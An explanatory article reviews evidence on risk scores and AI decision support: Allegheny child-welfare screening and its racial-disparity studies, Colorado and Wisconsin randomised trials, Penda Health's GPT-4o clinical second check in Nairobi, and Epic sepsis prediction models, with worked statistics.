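For the tool's first year and a half, a software fault made some of its database queries return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study over-reliance in real decisions. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made in 11,802 referrals.

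Staff had taken the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more of those with high scores. Among referrals that met the tool's threshold for near-automatic investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also overrode the tool at times. When the screen displayed a mandatory-investigation message, they investigated 66% of the time, although declining required a supervisor's approval. That fell to 57% when the correct score would not have triggered the message. Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the referrals they investigated in the first group and 15% of those in the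 second, which suggests that staff had chosen well.

Staff may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the same records correctly, so their decisions would have followed the true risk even if they had given the score little weight. The faulty messages may also have caused some unnecessary investigations, since 57% is well above the average of 45%. But many of these families probably had fairly high true scores, so the gap does not show how many unnecessary investigations the messages caused.

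These staff had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without them. As experienced staff leave, a similar fault could do more damage.

### Workers' effect on racial disparities

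In 2022 Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny staff with those the score alone would have produced. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). Their hypothetical rule was to investigate every referral scoring 15 or more.

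| Share of children investigated, 2016–18 | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff using the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Interviews suggest that staff narrowed the gap partly by disregarding old jail records, which the model can count. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

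The finding on racial gaps held up in the corrected data, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the original analysis, the score alone was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for staff. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. These accuracy figures also depend on later removals and referrals, which an investigation can itself affect.

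The hypothetical rule would also have investigated more children than staff did, about 59% of the Black and white children in the corrected data compared with about 47%. A fairer comparison would use the same number of investigations for both, although in the original data the gap was similar at other cut-offs.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the score to decide alone. They compare staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving white children. The tool narrowed that gap by about 3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly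 half. For removals, the researchers could use abuse referrals, which the county always investigates, as a comparison group, and the result was similar.

Two of these three researchers helped build the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can reflect changes unrelated to it. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures, which cover a shorter period and count children instead of referrals, the gap in investigations narrowed only from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Still, the two teams' main findings are compatible, because staff with the score can treat Black and white families more equally than they would by following the score alone, and more equally than staff did without it.

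### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot show whether the tool made children safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested a similar tool with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. After reading out the allegation, they looked up the family in the tool, which displayed a score for about half of the households, chosen at random, and no score for the rest. A household stayed in the same group if it was reported again.

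The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. It used past records but not the new allegation, which the team did have. Even high scores left much uncertainty. The estimated chance of removal was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. The interface also displayed these percentages, but teams seem to have discussed only the score. Using the score was optional, but the notes show that teams used it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

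Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit that research has linked to maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose team had access to the score (*p* = 0.046, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time). Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.068).

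This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six changes was significant by itself at the 5% level. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results. In an analysis they had not planned, they also found 60% fewer children in the worst 1% for harm.

Access to the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate, but the share of families investigated stayed at about 30%. The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. In both groups, the share investigated was almost the same at every level of the score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also came to less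 harm afterwards, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

### How a tool can help without being followed

A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, but a team with limited investigators needs to know where a visit would make the most difference:

benefit of a visit = risk of harm without the visit − risk of harm with it

Suppose one child has a 40% risk of serious harm, but a caseworker already sees the family every week, so another visit would lower the risk only to 38%. A second child has a 15% risk because a parent's violent new partner has just moved in, and a visit would lower it to 5%. A team that followed the risk score would visit the first child, even though visiting 100 children like the second would prevent harm to ten of them, and visiting 100 like the first would prevent harm to only two.

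Something similar may have happened in Colorado, where 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. There is some support for this in the discussion notes, where teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The reduction in harm was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the number itself may not have mattered much, because the researchers could not rule out that seeing any score simply reminded teams to consider the family's past.

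The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. No group in the trial worked this way, so the researchers relied on assumptions that favoured the score. Even then, the rule did no better than teams with the tool, and it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

In another randomised trial, professionals did act more on high scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County risk scores for some of 4,752 child referrals. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, but referrals measure safety less directly than hospital visits do, partly because a child in foster care no longer lives in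 the home that people were reporting.

### A pretrial score in Wisconsin

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, covering criminal history and age, to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

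Researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reanalysed the trial's interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025. The totals below are calculated from their counts.

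| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond, against a recommendation of cash bail | 21% | 17% |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of a signature bond | 9% | 7% |
| Cash bail in total | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation slightly more often after seeing it, but demanded cash bail about as often as before. To find out whether the decisions became more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to solve the selective labels problem. They could see whether someone released on a signature bond missed court, but not whether someone required to post cash bail would have returned without it.

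Randomisation gets round this when comparing the judge with and without the score. Suppose, hypothetically, that each group has 1,000 people:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 150 | 135 |
| Signature bond, returned to court | 600 | 605 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each group, *N*, would return to court if everyone received a signature bond. The judge alone demanded cash bail from *N* − 600 of these people, and the judge with the score demanded it from *N* − 605. The score therefore prevented 5 unnecessary demands for cash bail and 15 missed court dates, or 20 errors, whatever *N* is. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would not hold if the judge told defendants about the score.

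In the real data, access to the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The score alone did not decide bail for any defendant in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results it might have achieved. Cases where the judge and the score agree do not affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. In the judge-alone group, they disagreed in 284 cases. The judge granted a signature bond in 195 of these, so the outcomes are known, but they are unknown in the other 89. If more than 142 of the 195 defendants returned to court, the score alone would make more errors than the judge, even if the judge was wrong in all 89 of the other cases.

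Using bounds of this kind, the researchers found that the score alone would have been significantly less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Following the score would have imposed cash bail on too many people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

The trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. Its main error rate also gives an unnecessary demand for cash bail the same weight as a missed court date or a new crime, which many people would dispute. The Colorado tool may have been more useful because it condensed hundreds of facts that a team had little time to collect, while a judge can take in nine factors quickly. But the two trials measured different things, so the contrast could have other causes.

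### Fairness objections and the use of these tools today

Much of the criticism concerns the records used to calculate the scores. Families who rely on public services leave more traces in government databases than families who pay for private help. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* describes complaints from Allegheny families that diagnoses in public health insurance records raised their scores without any evidence of maltreatment. These concerns prompted a US Justice Department review in 2023. The tool's second version had already dropped public benefits records and most mental health data, but only because agencies had changed how they recorded them. The developers planned to restore some of the mental health data.

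Others object to the investigations that the scores help direct. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that child welfare systems put families at risk through excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that tools such as Allegheny's build these problems in. On this view, equal error rates for Black and white families would not be enough to justify a score.

Defenders reply that unaided workers are biased too, so the tool should be judged against them. Besides the narrower gaps in Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and unnecessary investigations became less common for both Black and white children. This is a serious answer to the claim that the tool made decisions less fair, but the stand-in problem still affects it because the researchers defined both kinds of error by later removals.

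The Colorado evidence on race is weaker than some accounts suggest. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, this difference largely disappeared, but the trial included only 170 Black children. A 2023 summary, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), lists a statistically significant fall in the Colorado trial's racial gaps in hospitalisation. Grimon and Mills have since traced a highly significant result in their earlier drafts to a software error, and now report that the reductions in these gaps are not statistically significant.

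Allegheny still uses its tool and advises other agencies on adopting similar ones. According to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, and Grimon and Mills say that concerns about bias have held back adoption in some states. In June 2026, *Recognize*, a report from the think tank FREOPP, urged agencies to adopt predictive analytics so that overloaded staff can spot families where concerns are escalating.

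## An AI second check in Nairobi primary care clinics

AI Consult, a tool used in a group of Kenyan clinics, checks for mistakes after a clinician records a finding, diagnosis or prescription. A child-protection team, by contrast, sees a risk score before it makes a decision.

The clinics belong to Penda Health, a social enterprise founded in 2012. Its 16 clinics are in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, and receive over 1,000 visits a day. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of study and a supervised internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, so clinical officers often have no senior colleague to consult. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, says her team may see five or six patients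 an hour.

### How AI Consult works

Penda introduced the first version of its AI tool in February 2024. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, such as a full review of the case. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found that clinicians used the tool in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024.

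In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with an automatic check, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). It runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name, along with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines, local disease patterns and examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

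| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

A clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, but the patient's blood test also showed anaemia. After AI Consult flagged this, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

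Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to reduce the number of red alerts about gaps in the patient's history to avoid alert fatigue.

### Checking a decision instead of suggesting one

In the Los Angeles experiment, a chatbot's suggestion appeared beside every question, so a wrong one could replace an answer the caseworker would have got right. AI Consult starts from the clinician's own decision. If it misses an error, the patient generally gets the same care as without the tool. Its effect depends on two quantities:

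errors prevented = errors made × share flagged × share of those corrected

errors added = correct decisions × share flagged × share of those changed for the worse

Suppose clinicians make an error in 300 of 1,000 visits. The tool flags 60% of the errors and clinicians correct half of those, which prevents 90 errors. It also flags 10% of the 700 correct decisions, and clinicians change one in ten of those for the worse, which adds 7 errors. Even if the tool flagged only 20% of the errors, it would prevent 30, still more than the 7 it adds.

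This arithmetic leaves out the effect of a green tick, which could reassure a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered. In the study by Korom and colleagues, independent doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's final response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Treatment errors were less common with green, but still too common for a clinician to rely on the tick. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

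The tool also depends on what the clinician types. It can flag a missing temperature, but it cannot account for a symptom that the patient mentioned and the clinician did not record.

### The study by Penda and OpenAI

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the others, the software ran the same checks but hid the alerts, so the researchers could count how many these clinicians would have seen. The published total is 39,849 visits, though the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579.

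To measure errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period of the study, from 1 March. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

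| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Since they did not know which group a record came from, this disagreement is more likely to have obscured the difference between the groups than to have created it, but it makes the error rates doubtful. According to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, the high baseline rates and the unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. The estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda is especially doubtful, because it depends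 on more than half of visits without the tool having a treatment error.

A more serious problem is that the doctors could judge only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool, compared with 490 for those without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better. This probably explains part of the large improvement in history-taking, and it may have affected the other ratings.

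Ten of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda, which built the tool, and seven for OpenAI, which supplies the model, so they had an interest in the result. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the rating doctors and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded rating limit how much this could have affected the findings. The researchers published their analysis code but not the patient data.

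### What active rollout added

In February, clinicians with the tool often ignored its red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as for colleagues who could not see the alerts. That month's 6% reduction in diagnostic errors and 4% reduction in treatment errors were not statistically significant.

In March, Penda began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits and coached others. Managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

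Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During February, Penda also fixed delays that had made alerts arrive too late and removed some inappropriate ones, such as warnings about missing blood pressure readings for children. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap, so some of the apparent improvement in error rates could be due to chance.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for the other clinicians. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning from the alerts. The clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that the model rated well. When GPT-4.1 rated the records, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% when doctors rated them. The researchers think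 the difference could reflect this change in note-writing.

The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it, a large difference for a clinician seeing five patients an hour.

### The randomised trial

The 2025 study found no clear benefit for patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The trial that Agweyu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 was designed to measure patient outcomes more reliably.

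The trial ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two Kenyan family physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

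Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of its authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in two groups, where the odds are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. Here, a ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against AI Consult. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers obtained 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08.

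The two can differ because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the groups ended up spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to return, the group with more patients there will have more failures, whatever the tool does. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how:

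| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. This is known as Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better guide because it compares patients within each clinic, which removes the distortion.

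The adjusted figure still does not show that the tool works, because its interval includes 1, the value for no effect. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds. In the raw count, the group with the tool had more failures. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

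### How large an effect the trial could detect

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions of any kind halve the failure rate in general primary care. The number of patients required rises steeply for smaller effects:

patients per group = 1.5 × 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 1.5 is the trial's allowance for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

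| Fall in treatment failure | Relative reduction | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 50% | 7,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 25% | 32,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | 13% | 128,000 |

These totals come from the formula and do not allow for patients who drop out. The last row assumes that failures would fall by the same proportion as treatment errors did in the earlier study. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gave NPR a similar estimate of 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

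The small number of serious events also limits the trial's evidence on safety. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the comparison group went to hospital or died, and reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. But the interval for the tool's effect on the odds of these events runs from a 70% reduction to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but caution in the discussion that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

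### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's six expert physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, what the clinicians did about them, and whether that response was justified.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
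| Was the clinician's choice justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

The experts approved of 91.8% of the advice but only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses to it. Over-reliance can explain little of this gap, because only 42 alerts gave advice that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. In most of the unjustified responses, clinicians must have failed to make full use of reasonable advice, the same under-reliance that limited the Los Angeles caseworkers.

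Clinicians made more choices that the experts considered unjustified when they followed the AI's advice in part than when they ignored it. A clinician might, for instance, add anaemia to the diagnosis but not order the test that would find its cause. Clinicians ignored 232 alerts completely, followed 195 fully and followed 573 in part. The experts considered 716 of these choices unjustified. Even if those included every alert that was ignored or fully followed, the other 289 must involve partial compliance, so the experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in at least half of the 573 partial cases.

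The experts' verdict may be too harsh. They were reading records, while the clinician saw the patient in person and may have known that the patient could not afford a test. Some alerts were also wrong about what had happened. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained that the tool showed red for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Advice can also be safe but not worth acting on. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are rarely wrong.

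Still, such reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians were free to ignore it. In that respect, it resembled the first month of the 2025 study more than the period of active promotion. A trial that included the coaching and individual feedback might have found a larger effect.

Clinicians who are encouraged to follow more alerts may also follow more bad ones. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 uses of the older, button-operated version and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 cases, most often an unsuitable medicine. In 67 of those cases (58%), the clinician's final notes reflected at least part of the harmful advice, although clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of all cases. Some of this advice may have matched what the clinician already planned, but these figures are no evidence that clinicians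 were good at filtering it out. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

Some of the model's mistakes came from missing local context. It misread "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is not a concern in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Penda can correct errors like these in the model's instructions. More than nine in ten red alerts are already reasonable, so a better model could improve them only slightly. It might help more by finding the errors that now get a green tick.

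### From better decisions to better outcomes

Experts rated 2,000 records from the trial. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Patient outcomes over 14 days did not clearly improve.

The decisions improved less than the notes did. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the experts may partly have been rating the model's writing. When the researchers looked at specific decisions, they found no clear improvement. Clinicians correctly treated 42% of feverish patients when they had the tool and 46% when they didn't, where correct treatment could mean withholding antibiotics. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Some of these comparisons involve few patients and could have missed a modest benefit, but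 they are a reason to be cautious about the experts' ratings.

Even if decisions did improve, many patients would have recovered anyway. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or infection, and many such illnesses clear up without treatment. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. For example, a patient with a cold gets better care by avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic, but recovers at about the same speed.

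Other benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Njeri was treating a four-month-old boy for what she thought was a cold when a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy might well have got over his cold within 14 days and counted as a treatment success. The same is true of anaemia and high blood pressure, which do most of their damage over months or years.

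Patients may not be able to follow a good plan, for example because they cannot pay for a medicine or travel to a specialist. In both groups, only 5% to 6% of the patients clinicians identified as at risk of diabetes had a test for it.

A rough calculation shows how a real improvement could disappear:

failures prevented = treatment errors prevented × share of such errors that cause a failure within 14 days

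The 2025 study implies that AI Consult prevents about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. Assuming one in 20 of those errors would have led to a failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent three to four failures per 1,000 patients. That is close to the trial's adjusted estimate of five, and far too small an effect for a trial of this size to detect.

Asking patients how they are doing may not help either. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may be more satisfied when they leave with a prescription, even one they do not need. A study of conditions such as anaemia or high blood pressure, with blood tests or blood pressure readings several months later, could find a benefit with far fewer patients than a general trial.

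The tool is cheap enough that even a small benefit could justify it. The model costs about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient in the trial. However, the researchers had not planned the analysis that found this saving, and the four cents do not include software, training or coaching. Mateen is working to bring the tool to other health systems. Penda already had regular audits and years of experience with digital records, so clinics with weaker care might have more to gain from AI Consult. But they would find it harder to provide the support that Penda's clinicians needed before they acted on the alerts.

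## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

A sepsis alert in an American hospital can interrupt a nurse about a patient nobody yet suspects is seriously ill, whereas the alerts in the Nairobi clinics responded to something a clinician had just typed.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. According to Healthcare Brew's *How UC San Diego Health used AI to reduce its sepsis mortality* (2024), at least 1.7 million people in the United States develop sepsis each year, and about 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care. Sepsis can progress to septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites evidence that more adults with septic shock survive if they receive effective antibiotics within an hour of the fall in blood pressure. But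 hospitals can't treat every feverish patient for sepsis, because unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

### From vital signs to an alert

Many American hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies their electronic health records. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Every 15 minutes, it takes 66 features from a patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and passes them through a long series of small decision trees. One tree might check whether the heart rate is high and, if so, whether the white blood cell count is also high, then raise or lower the patient's sepsis score. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

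The result is a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each health system chooses a threshold, and staff see an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

### The arithmetic for 1,000 hospital visits

Tuttle and colleagues ran the model silently at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024, using Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of 31,951 visits. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%.

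In 1,000 such visits, 33 patients develop sepsis. The tool flags about 20 of them and misses 13. It also flags 12.4% of the other 967 patients, producing 120 false alerts. Staff therefore have to assess 140 patients to find 20 cases, or seven per case.

The middle row of the table shows this result. The other two rows are estimates from a standard bell-curve model that fits the published figures well.

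| Threshold | Sensitivity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alerts | Patients to assess per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80% | 26 | 7 | 259 | 11 |
| 25 | 62% | 20 | 13 | 120 | 7 |
| Higher | 40% | 13 | 20 | 42 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold finds six more cases but produces 139 more false alerts, or about 23 for each extra case. That may be worthwhile if an alert only prompts a nurse to look at the patient, but not if it leads straight to antibiotics.

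These figures count each patient once, although a patient can trigger many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour and counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours. By this measure, only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. The measure is stricter partly because it treats an alert ten hours before sepsis as false.

### Epic's first model and its replacement

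Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model flagged 18% of patients but caught only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Many of the sepsis patients the Epic Sepsis Model caught were already getting prompt treatment. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, only 183 had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

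Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version's weaknesses may have included using antibiotic orders as a predictor and relying on non-clinical definitions of sepsis. The second version addressed these concerns and lets each health system adjust the model to its own past patients.

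A study compared the original and new versions of a sepsis alert in 227,091 visits at four health systems, with thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. The new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

### Alerts that follow the clinician's suspicion

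A doctor worried about a feverish patient may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, and the order goes into the record at once. In past records, patients with such orders often turned out to have sepsis, so a model trained on those records may raise the patient's score. The doctor then receives an alert about a patient they already suspect has sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether Epic's model had this problem. They measured how often a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without, the same measure used for the Allegheny score, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 53% when they used only scores from before a blood culture order, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It was 47% before any sign of treatment, according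 to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. The model therefore did about as well as chance when an alert would have been most useful.

The second version does much better on the same measure. Wong and colleagues found that it scored 82% to 92% before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and still scored 80% to 90% before clinicians ordered relevant tests or antibiotics. The typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system.

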